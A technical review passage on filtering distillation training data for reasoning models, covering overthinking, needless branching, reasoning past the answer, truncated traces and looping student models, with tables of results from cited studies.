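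| Trace | Tokens another teacher needed for the same question | Steps that open a new approach | Token at which the answer is settled | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,500 | 10% | 7,800 | None: the question is hard |
| B | 600 | 10% | 7,700 | Long for an easy question |
| C | 6,500 | 45% | 7,600 | Keeps switching approach |
| D | 6,000 | 10% | 3,000 | Continues after the answer |

A limit of 7,000 tokens would remove all four, including the one worth keeping. To find trace B, a developer has to compare its length with the difficulty of its question. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Past the Answer* that the average length of a model's own traces is a bad measure of difficulty, because overthinking inflates it. The length of a second teacher's solution to the same question is a better measure, although that teacher may overthink too.

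To detect needless branching in trace C, a program can count words such as "alternatively", or a language model can label each step. Both methods also count branches that a hard problem requires.

Analyzing trace D requires finding the point where the answer becomes recoverable. Caldarella and colleagues cut a trace after every step, add a line that makes the model answer immediately, and note the first cut at which it answers correctly. If the model reasons past that point, they call the overthinking *verbose* when it keeps the right answer and *harmful* when it ends up wrong. Filtering by final answer with a correct key removes the harmful kind, so the only overthinking left in the training data is verbose.

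This method can cut a trace far too early for training. The models tested could often answer correctly with no written reasoning, so cutting there would leave a bare answer. Lee and colleagues found that traces that state the answer without the reasoning needed to reach it do a lot of damage. The method also gives a long trace hundreds of chances to hit the right answer by luck. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 when it finished its reasoning and 91.7% when Caldarella and colleagues picked the best stopping point in hindsight, and some of that gap is probably luck.

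In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) look for the answer in the text instead. A language model reads the trace and lists every line that states a candidate answer, right or wrong. People checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% to be correctly identified.

Single words are a less reliable guide. *REA-RL* (2025) reports that cutting a response at its first reflective word greatly reduced accuracy, because models also reflect halfway through a solution. Cutting at the fifth such word worked better on easy tests but still greatly reduced accuracy on hard ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) targets only reflections that confirm an already correct step, which differ from other reflections in how probable their first word is. Suppressing them while a model answers shortened its output without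 reducing accuracy. Both studies concern how models answer questions, so they provide little direct evidence about what to delete from training data.

### Removing traces because they are long

Guha and colleagues trained student models on 12,000 traces from their OpenThoughts3 dataset and on shortened versions of the same data. In one version they removed the self-reflection that begins with phrases such as "wait" or "but wait". In the others they dropped every trace above a length limit.

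| Training data | Average trace length (tokens) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 44.1 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 41.8 |
| Limit of 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-reflection removed | 328 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 29.4 |

The other two tests in the average cover science and programming. Accuracy fell with every reduction in length, and Guha and colleagues conclude that both self-reflection and long reasoning are essential. However, the last row is weak evidence about self-reflection because the edit deleted 97% of the text, leaving the student model hardly any reasoning to train on.

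The length limits don't shorten the traces they keep, but they shrink the dataset and probably remove most of the hard questions. Without comparing against a random selection of the same size, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from having fewer traces.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, removed the longest 20% of about 500,000 mathematics traces by DeepSeek-R1, all with right answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests fell by 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The loss for Qwen2.5-7B was 6.5 points when it could write up to 96,000 tokens per response instead of 32,000. A shortage of data can't explain these losses, because some 400,000 traces remained. The longest traces must have contained something useful, either harder questions or practice at keeping a long solution on track.

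An earlier result suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the length of the traces. When Guha and colleagues kept only the shortest mathematics answers, the student did about as well as with a random selection. That filter appears to have chosen among several answers to the same question, so it would have left the mix of questions unchanged. If so, dropping questions that need long traces does more harm than choosing a shorter trace for a given question, which does almost none.

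### Long traces on easy questions

A direct test would use only easy questions and compare removing their longest traces with removing the same number of traces from those questions at random. None of the experiments described here does this, so the evidence for filtering out trace B is indirect.

Such traces are common. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. The models reached their first candidate answer earlier and stated more candidates per response on MATH-500 than on the much harder AIME, so they did more rechecking on the easier problems.

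The closest thing to a filter for this flaw is one of two that Li, Xi and colleagues tried. A second teacher, gpt-oss-120b, had solved the same 500,000 problems, and they used its traces to measure the excess length of R1's:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{steps in R1's trace} - \text{steps in gpt-oss's trace}}{\text{steps in R1's trace}}$$

If R1 takes 200 steps and gpt-oss takes 80, the excess is 0.6. Removing the 10% of traces with the highest excess raised average accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the shorter response limit, and 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the longer one. Removing 20% helped less, with gains of 1.0, 0.2 and 1.5 points respectively.

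This measure can also flag a hard question on which gpt-oss happened to find a shortcut, so it doesn't isolate easy questions. The experiment also had no random control, although removing a random tenth of such a large dataset would probably change little. The comparison with removing the longest traces is more informative, because both filters remove long traces but only the one that takes the question into account helped, while removing the longest traces did harm.

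Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, offer less direct support. They had three teacher models answer the same 1.89 million questions, retrying each question until a response passed an automatic check, and trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on each teacher's responses. On mathematics, AM-Thinking-v1 wrote more very short traces and more very long ones than DeepSeek-R1, although the two teachers' average trace lengths over the whole dataset were almost the same (3,757 and 3,785 tokens).

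| Teacher | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens per response | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 98.4 | 3,496 | 72.2 | 18,199 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.9 | 6,429 | 62.2 | 16,976 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.8 | 3,613 | 52.8 | 13,496 |

The model trained on AM-Thinking-v1's traces wrote short responses on the easier test, MATH-500, and long ones on the harder test, and it was the most accurate student on both. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of trace lengths in its training data. But the model trained on R1's traces wrote equally short responses on MATH-500 and scored lower, and the teachers differ in many ways besides length. The study also comes from the team that built AM-Thinking-v1.

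### Needless branching

Li, Xi and colleagues set out to explain why student models learned much more from gpt-oss's reasoning traces than from R1's, even though both models had solved the same problems correctly.

| Student | Trained on R1's traces (%) | Trained on gpt-oss's traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

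Neither more training nor longer responses closed the gap. The students fitted R1's traces better, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss. R1's traces contain more routine, predictable text, which lowers the average loss without helping the student learn much. Choosing the teacher with the lower training loss would have meant choosing R1, the worse teacher here.

A language model sorted the steps in R1's and gpt-oss's traces into four kinds: proposing a new approach, deducing something from the current one, verifying, and backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1 often named an idea and moved on before working it out. Its student did the same on new problems, sometimes returning to ideas it had already abandoned.

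They then deleted 10% of the steps at random from every trace and trained the students again. Accuracy fell considerably for students of gpt-oss but only slightly for students of R1, which even improved on some tests. This fits the idea that many of R1's steps don't help reach the answer.

Still, two teachers can differ in many ways that affect a student, so a better test compares R1's own traces with each other. For each trace, Li, Xi and colleagues calculated the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". They then trained some students on the traces with the lowest shares and others on those with the highest.

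| Student (response limit in tokens) | All traces (%) | Least-branching 90% (%) | Least-branching 80% (%) | Least-branching half (%) | Most-branching half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (32,000) | 57.4 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (32,000) | 49.5 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (96,000) | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Training on any of the nine filtered sets gave higher scores than training on the full set, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The largest gain on AIME 2025 was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B trained on the least-branching half. That is about one and a half questions out of thirty, although averaging 32 attempts per question removes most of the randomness from sampling answers.

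Again, there is no random subset of each size to serve as a control, but the average of the two halves is a partial substitute. That average is 57.9% for Qwen3-8B and 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with the shorter limit, both close to the score with all the data. A random half would therefore probably have scored about the same as the full set, and the gains of 1 to 2 points in these two rows come from which traces were kept. In the last row the halves average 53.2%, somewhat below the full set, so losing data may have lowered the score somewhat there.

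The benefit of filtering does not seem to come from students hitting the response limit less often. A student that branches constantly is more likely to hit the limit before it answers, so raising the limit should have reduced the benefit. Instead, the benefit of removing 10% of the traces doubled for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

Both students in these filtering tests are Qwen models. The method at least takes little compute, since it only counts a few words and needs neither a second teacher nor a language model to read the traces.

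### Reasoning past the answer

Most of the reflection that reasoning models write after their first answer only confirms it. Kang and colleagues compared each candidate answer with the one before and found that more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

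He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, tested the effect of removing this kind of text from the training data. They took 4,780 mathematics traces with correct answers, generated by two teacher models, one Qwen3 and one DeepSeek. An editor model, Qwen3.5-27B, marked where each trace had established its conclusion, and they deleted the reasoning after that point but kept the final answer. The editor could not rewrite anything. In the pens example, this edit would keep "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33" and the answer, and delete the recounting in between.

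They also trained a much smaller model to imitate the editor. It reads the trace sentence by sentence and predicts the last sentence worth keeping, using about a fiftieth of the editor's compute. To check that it had not just learned one teacher's style, they trained it on one teacher's traces and tested it on the other's.

The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GSM8K. The last column shows results for a simpler heuristic that He and colleagues took from the study by Li, Xi and colleagues.

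| Student | Teacher | Unedited (%) | Editor's cut (%) | Learned cut (%) | Heuristic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3 | 36.3 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 80.9 |

The gain for Llama-3.2-3B is large and appears on all three tests. With the Qwen3 traces, its MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 41.8% and its GSM8K score from 69.0% to 75.4%.

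The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much less convincing. AMC 2023 has only 40 questions, and the editor's cut gained three with one set of traces and two with the other. The average on the two larger tests fell by half a point with the Qwen3 traces and rose by half a point with the DeepSeek traces. With the Qwen3 traces, the student scored a point lower after the learned cut than it did with the unedited traces.

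Cutting traces at the wrong point can be worse than leaving them whole. He and colleagues also removed the end of each trace at a random point, matching the average length that the learned cut removed. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 29.0%, compared with 49.3% for the learned cut and 41.1% for no cut. Because a random cut often falls before the reasoning is complete, this result reflects the effect of incomplete reasoning more than that of shorter traces. He and colleagues accept that separating the effect of length from the effect of content would take further experiments.

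They also looked for a reason in the traces. The probability that a separate model assigned to the right answer rose steadily as it read the part the editor kept, then fell as it read the deleted part. So the extra checking seems to lower confidence in an answer already reached, at least for a model reading the trace.

### Small students that cannot stop

In that experiment, the student Llama-3.2-3B wrote about 3,500 to 5,000 tokens per response after training on unedited traces, and about 1,900 after training on the traces the editor had shortened. The other student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote about 500 tokens with either version. It had apparently never adopted the long style, so shortening the traces had little excess length to remove from its responses.

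One printed response shows how training on long, unedited traces can keep a small student model from settling on an answer. In the problem, a man drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 miles per hour, then heads back through heavy traffic, and the student has to find how far from home he is 4 hours later. The right answer is 45 miles, but the student got 315, then 175, and went back and forth over which was correct until it ran out of tokens.

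*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that small models often fail by writing long, repetitive answers. It examined Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with either short traces by a Gemini model or much longer ones by DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini judged that over 60% of the wrong answers on MATH-500 from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the long traces were excessively long and repetitive. Larger models repeated themselves less, and so did models trained on the short traces. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times and a single paragraph 180 times.

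The two sets of traces come from different teachers, so something other than length may have contributed. But length is a plausible cause, because the SFT loss counts the marker that ends a response only once per trace. A trace of 8,000 tokens therefore gives the student one example of stopping and thousands of examples of continuing. Zhang and colleagues looked at a looping model's predictions at the end of each repetition and found the stop marker among its five most likely next tokens 87.5% of the time, though its probability was too low to end the loop.

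Some of the repetition may come from too little training. Kopiczko and colleagues found that student models finished far more of their responses after many passes over the data than after one. More passes over unedited traces might therefore fix part of the problem that He and colleagues addressed by editing.

If looping explains most of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B, larger students should gain less from the same edit. A simple check would be to count how many of Llama-3.2-3B's responses ended without an answer before and after the edit. He and colleagues also had each student always choose its most likely next token, which makes loops more common, so the gain might be smaller with ordinary sampling. Their comparison leaves out each student's score before fine-tuning, which would show whether the edited traces improved Llama-3.2-3B or only harmed it less than the unedited ones did.

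### When more checking helped

Kang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. They started with traces that had reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, then at its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the teacher write a proper ending from each cut. They reduced the six resulting datasets to 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions, and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

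They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces cut at the first, even though the longer traces covered half as many questions. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often. The models trained on longer traces did not get better at catching their own mistakes.

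Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with repeated answer checks often show the student more than one way to solve the problem. A second experiment supports the idea that students do not learn from the corrections themselves. It used 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. When the researchers varied the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%, accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 points, with no clear trend.

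The two studies can both be right, because they cut the traces at different points. The first answer in a trace may be a guess that comes before any good reasons for it. The editor in He et al. had to keep the reasoning that supports the answer, so it would often cut later in the trace. The student models in Kang et al. were also larger and less likely to fall into loops.

This is probably the nearest test of long traces on easy questions, since a question is usually easy for a model that states the right answer more than six times. The result counts against removing such traces, at least if only accuracy matters. But students trained on the longest traces used 5,636 more reflection tokens per response than students trained on the shortest, so a developer who pays for every token might prefer to give up the 4-point gain.

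### Trimming the middle

Detours and repeated checks also build up in the middle of a trace. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut out the middle, about 20% of all tokens, without judging which steps were needed. For comparison, they also trained students on the beginnings alone and on the endings alone. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

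| Student | Training data | Whole traces (%) | Both ends (%) | Beginning only (%) | Ending only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1K, 1,000 traces | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | s1K, 1,000 traces | 63.9 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | OpenThoughts3, 100,000 traces | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | OpenThoughts3, 100,000 traces | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

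Training on both ends of each trace gave higher scores than training on whole traces in all four comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 1.7 points. For Qwen2.5-32B, nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from the 30 questions in AIME 2024. These results are better evidence that a fifth of the text can be removed without lowering scores than that removing it raises them.

Other ways of shortening the traces did worse. On the s1K data, keeping randomly chosen steps lowered the average to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and 58.2% for Qwen3-8B. Having Claude condense the traces lowered it to 60.1% for Qwen2.5-32B, a loss of more than 13 points. Hwang and colleagues suspect that Claude's rewriting disturbed the wording and structure of the reasoning, and they had little control over how much Claude removed.

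They argue that a student model can fill a gap in the middle of a trace from what it has already learned. To test this, they had a model replace part of each trace with its own text, then measured the perplexity of the original answer, where lower means a better fit. Perplexity fell from 1.54 to 1.52 when the middle was replaced, but rose to 1.56 for the beginning and 1.58 for the end. The pattern fits their explanation, but differences this small are weak support for it.

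In practice, this may help with traces that exceed the length limit for training. Training code commonly cuts these off at the limit, which removes the end and often the answer. Removing the same number of tokens from the middle would keep both the problem's set-up and its conclusion.

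## Truncated and incomplete traces

The harm a cut-off trace does to the student depends largely on what follows the cut. If nothing follows, the student can still learn something from the text before the cut. If the pipeline adds an answer or an end marker, the student learns to stop before it has finished reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics can fall by 30 points or more.

Many student models also fail to finish their own responses, usually because they repeat text until they run out of tokens. Truncated or repetitive training data explains little of this problem.

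### How traces lose their endings

A teacher model can reach its output limit partway through a solution. The truncated trace rarely contains a final answer, so an answer filter normally removes it.

The training code can also cut a trace that exceeds the context length, the number of tokens the student can process at once. An answer filter can't catch this, because it checks the trace before the cut. Developers set these limits because long examples need a lot of memory. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2025) found that training on only the first half of each example reduced peak memory use from 68.2 to 36.6 GiB in one set-up.

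Finally, a pipeline can make a truncated trace look complete. Software that formats training chats often adds an end marker to whatever text it receives, and some pipelines append the stored answer to every trace. The truncated solution to the pens problem would then read "4 × 12 = 48. Now take away the 15 pens that", followed immediately by "Answer: 33".

### What the student learns from each kind of cut

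If a trace breaks off after token *k*, its SFT loss is

$$-\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\big]$$

If a trace is cut after *k* tokens and no end marker is added, its loss consists of exactly the first *k* terms of the loss for the whole trace. The terms for the remaining reasoning, the answer and the end marker are missing. The cut trace therefore gives the student no example of finishing, but it doesn't teach the student to run on either, since nothing after the cut enters the loss. The student has to learn when to stop from the complete traces or from earlier training.

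A false ending adds a term that the whole trace never had:

$$-\log p(\text{end} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

If the student gave the end marker a probability of 0.0001 at that point, this term adds 9.2 to the loss, far more than an ordinary token, and so produces a large correction. Suppose 10% of the traces end falsely, each after a randomly chosen step out of about 50. A student that can't tell these points from others will learn to stop with a probability of about 0.2% after every step, and roughly a tenth of its responses will end too early. A student that always picks its most likely next token would not stop early, because a token with a probability of 0.2% is never the most likely one. If every cut falls at the same length, the student may learn to stop early only near that length.

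A pasted answer does a different kind of damage, because it trains the student to produce "33" after half a solution. The student can do this only by guessing or by working out the remaining steps without writing them down. It can work out the steps this way for the pens problem, but not for most competition problems.

### A test of false endings

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) compared full reasoning traces with two shortened versions. They collected about 283,000 traces with correct answers from a large Qwen3.5 model and had another model, Ministral-3-14B, rewrite each one much more briefly. For the other short version, they deliberately cut each original trace to the length of its rewrite but kept the final answer. Both short versions had about 12% as many training tokens as the original. The table shows the student models' accuracy on mathematics tests.

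| Student | Whole traces (%) | Rewritten traces (%) | Cut traces with the answer kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4 | 89.5 | 61.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6 | 87.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 68.1 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The three versions have the same questions and final answers, and the two short versions are equally long, so neither difficulty nor length can explain the gap between the last two columns. The cut traces give the answer without the steps leading up to it, which the rewritten traces still include.

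Qwen3.5-9B's responses shrank from an average of 1,814 tokens to 370 after it trained on the cut traces. It still reasoned for about twice as long as the student trained on the rewritten traces (a median of 316 tokens versus 148), probably because an arbitrary cut is harder to predict than the end of an argument, where the rewritten traces stop.

A developer could easily miss this damage. Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy across all subjects fell by only 3.6 points, because most of the test questions were multiple-choice and many were about medicine. The training loss would not reveal it either, since it ended lower for the cut traces than for the rewritten ones. The answer-conditioned traces that Lee and colleagues tested also did little harm on multiple-choice tests.

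The experiment is extreme because it cut every trace and removed nearly nine-tenths of the text. It also had no comparison with the same cuts but no answer attached, so it cannot separate the effect of the false ending from the effect of the missing steps.

### Hard questions run out of tokens first

Traces that hit a length limit come disproportionately from harder problems. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models programming problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. QwQ-32B ran out of tokens on 1.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and on 20.5% of those in the harder LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 31.2%.

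Here is an invented dataset with one trace per question and a limit of 16,000 tokens:

| Difficulty | Questions | Share of traces cut | Complete traces | Average length of complete traces (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3,000 | 1% | 2,970 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 10% | 2,700 | 5,000 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 40% | 1,800 | 9,000 |

The 16,000-token limit truncates 1,530 traces, or 17% of the total. Removing them lowers the share of hard questions from 33% to 24%. It also removes 41% of the training tokens, because every truncated trace is as long as the limit allows. A comparison between the filtered and unfiltered sets would therefore test the effect of three changes at once: fewer incomplete traces, easier questions and much less text.

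Dropping the cut traces also makes the training data understate how long hard problems take, because every solution left is shorter than 16,000 tokens. Bare cuts avoid this because they correctly show that the teacher was still working at that point.

That argument assumes the teacher was making progress. Huang and colleagues counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. Of the 3,298 responses that ran out of tokens, 2,848 (86.4%) were loops. If the same share applied to the invented dataset, only about 210 of the 1,530 cut traces would contain sound reasoning that needed more tokens. Raising the token limit would let those finish but waste tokens on the rest. The share of loops is probably lower for a strong teacher whose responses are sampled with more randomness.

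Sampling a new trace from the teacher model, as developers do after wrong answers, is a better way to keep the hard questions, although the traces for some of them nearly always exceed 16,000 tokens.

### Students that never finish

The clearest evidence that students can get stuck in loops they didn't copy from their training traces comes from *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026). The study trained models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words against 14 criteria of creative writing. Some students learned to write only the final report, and others to write a long reasoning trace first. The students trained without traces completed at least 99.9% of their reports. With traces, Qwen3-8B completed 87.1%, Qwen3-4B 85.9% and Nemotron-8B 90.9%.

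Most of the failures (88.6%) were loops inside the reasoning. In one, Nemotron-8B repeated a remark, about how the story began, 703 times.

Liu and colleagues then searched the training data for similar repetition. Only 4 of the 237,271 traces were as repetitive as the median failed response, while 12.9% of Qwen3-8B's responses failed. Direct imitation can't explain a difference that large. Milder repetition in the data could still have contributed, since the count covers only extreme cases.

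About 96% of the loops occurred when the student was working on one of three criteria, all of which involve listing examples from the story. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both looped on the same story, they did so at the same criterion 97% of the time.

The training method also affects how often a model runs to the token limit. Griot and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on short, complete traces rewritten by a Llama model. When they updated all its weights, it ran to the 8,192-token limit on 23.1% of test questions. When they trained it on the same traces with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it almost never did. Leaving out the traces does not reliably prevent the problem, since two of their student models trained on answers alone ran to the limit on nearly every question.

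### Why reasoning models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares students with their teacher on AIME problems. When each model always chose its most likely next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the paper attributes the difference to errors in learning. Guha and colleagues built the OpenThinker3 training data without an answer filter, so some looping traces may have remained and widened the gap.

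One such error arises when the right step is hard to identify but going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise rereads the problem. A student that can't tell the right step from *n* − 1 plausible alternatives spreads its probability over all of them:

$$p(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad p(\text{reread}) = p$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each possible step has a probability of 0.14 and rereading has a probability of 0.3. The teacher would usually move forward, but a student that always picks the likeliest option rereads the problem, returns to the same choice and rereads it again.

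Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch to navigate a simple maze, in which five paths lead out from a central point and one reaches the goal. At every point, the example routes moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. With long paths, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a path. With shorter paths, the right choice was easier to learn, and the looping disappeared.

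Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version, the example routes followed random paths until one worked. The model learned almost equal probabilities for the five paths, but its small errors tended to favour the same path each time it returned to the centre. It reached the goal 44% of the time when it always chose the most likely path and about 99% when it chose with some randomness. Training on routes that favoured untried paths raised the success rate without randomness to 100%. If this carries over to language models, traces in which the teacher tries something new after a failure may help prevent loops.

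A few looping examples in the training data can make it harder for a model to escape a loop. When one training route in a thousand only looped, the model assigned a higher probability to going back with each repetition. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in their student models, although extreme repetition was about 60 times rarer in their training data. Pipis and colleagues suggest that repetitive text from pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, can also have this effect.

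Choosing tokens more randomly reduces looping but doesn't fix the gaps in what the student learned. On 200 stories, it lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the model's scores agreed slightly less with the reference scores. OpenThinker3's responses were still longer than its teacher's after most of the loops had gone.

### Cutting traces on purpose

Some researchers deliberately shorten every trace, and their models lose little accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 students on only the first half of each example, counting the question, reasoning and answer together. On AIME 2024 and 2025, these students kept an average of 91% of the accuracy they reached when trained on whole examples, across five datasets and three pairs of teacher and student. Students trained on the second half did much worse.

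The midpoint usually fell inside the reasoning, so most examples contained no final answer and no end marker. The students still scored well, which supports the idea that simply cutting traces short leaves the ability to finish mostly intact, at least in models that already have it. The students had up to 32,768 tokens for each response, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not response length.

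Still, 91% overstates how harmless the cuts are. It is a share of total accuracy, including whatever the students could do before training, so they kept a smaller share of what training added. The training also put half of the loss weight on matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provides far more information per token than the ordinary SFT loss. With the SFT loss alone, cutting the traces lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 18.2% to 13.4% on AIME 2024 and from 20.0% to 16.0% on AIME 2025, so it kept 74% and 80% of its accuracy.

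These cuts also fall in different places from accidental ones. A fixed length limit leaves easy traces whole and cuts the hard ones, often before any answer appears. Chen and colleagues instead started from finished examples of fewer than about 4,000 tokens and cut each in proportion to its length, so hard questions lost no larger a share than easy ones. On average, the right answer first appeared between 41% and 56% of the way through, so many of the shortened examples still contained it.

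*Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) describes a way to choose where to cut a trace. It uses binary search to find the shortest opening that a model judges sufficient to solve the problem. The search starts at the midpoint, then moves earlier if the model judges the opening sufficient and later if it doesn't. Each test halves the remaining range, so a trace of 300 sentences needs about nine tests.

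*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) trains a model to answer from unfinished reasoning. A frozen copy of the model writes a full trace and an answer. The model being trained gets only the start of that trace, cut at a random point, and learns to match the copy's probabilities for the answer. The loss covers only the answer, so the model gets no direct training to stop reasoning where the trace was cut. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy when it could reason for at most 512 or 8,192 tokens before having to answer.

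| Data for training and testing | 512 tokens, before (%) | 512 tokens, after (%) | 8,192 tokens, before (%) | 8,192 tokens, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 93.6 |
| MATH | 45.4 | 58.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Countdown | 60.3 | 63.2 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Dolci (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 15.5 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

Accuracy improved on all four datasets under the tight limit, but fell by 10 points on Dolci under the loose one. The frozen copy could write at most 8,192 tokens of its own before the researchers forced it to answer. On problems as hard as Dolci's, it probably often ran out of tokens before finishing, so the model would have learned to match guesses made from unfinished work. Consistent with this explanation, the same model's accuracy on Dolci rose to 39.3% after training on GSM8K, where traces are much shorter. However, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5 points.

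### Filters for completeness and repetition

A program can check whether a trace is complete with little compute, by looking for a final answer and an end marker and recording whether the teacher stopped by itself or hit its length limit. The check should run again after the training code has cut traces to the context length, and before any step that adds an answer or an end marker. Repetition is harder to define. Counting repeated 30-grams catches exact loops but can miss traces that repeat the same point in different words.

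The format, repetition and length checks in the pipelines of Zhao and colleagues and *RECAST* already do part of this.

Huang and colleagues built a stricter filter for a model that learns from its own traces. Their method samples three responses per question, discards those with wrong answers, empty reasoning or loops, and keeps the shortest of the rest. It then checks again for invalid output and drops every trace longer than the median length plus the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a trace's length from the median length. About half of all traces lie within that distance, so the length rule would drop about a quarter of them if lengths were spread evenly on both sides of the median, and it drops more when a few are very long. The rule therefore removes many complete traces along with any remaining loops.

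One study compared a filter that selects correct, complete and short traces with ordinary SFT on the same model's unfiltered traces, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With the filter, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.8 points higher on four programming tasks, and the reasoning was 5% to 27% shorter. Because the filter selects for all three properties together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

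None of these experiments isolates the effect of removing cut traces from the data. A direct test would take questions for which the teacher produced both a cut trace and a complete one, then train one student on the cut traces and another on the complete ones. Comparing the first student with a third, trained without those questions, would show whether a cut trace is better than none.

The loss formula suggests that the effect of filtering would depend on how a trace was cut. Deleting a sound trace that merely breaks off discards thousands of useful tokens and can't restore the missing ending. Removing loops and false endings is much easier to justify.

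## Flawed instruction data without long reasoning

Much fine-tuning data contains no long reasoning. It pairs an instruction, such as a request to summarise an email or classify a review, with a short response. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so developers can't check responses against an answer key and have to judge quality in other ways.

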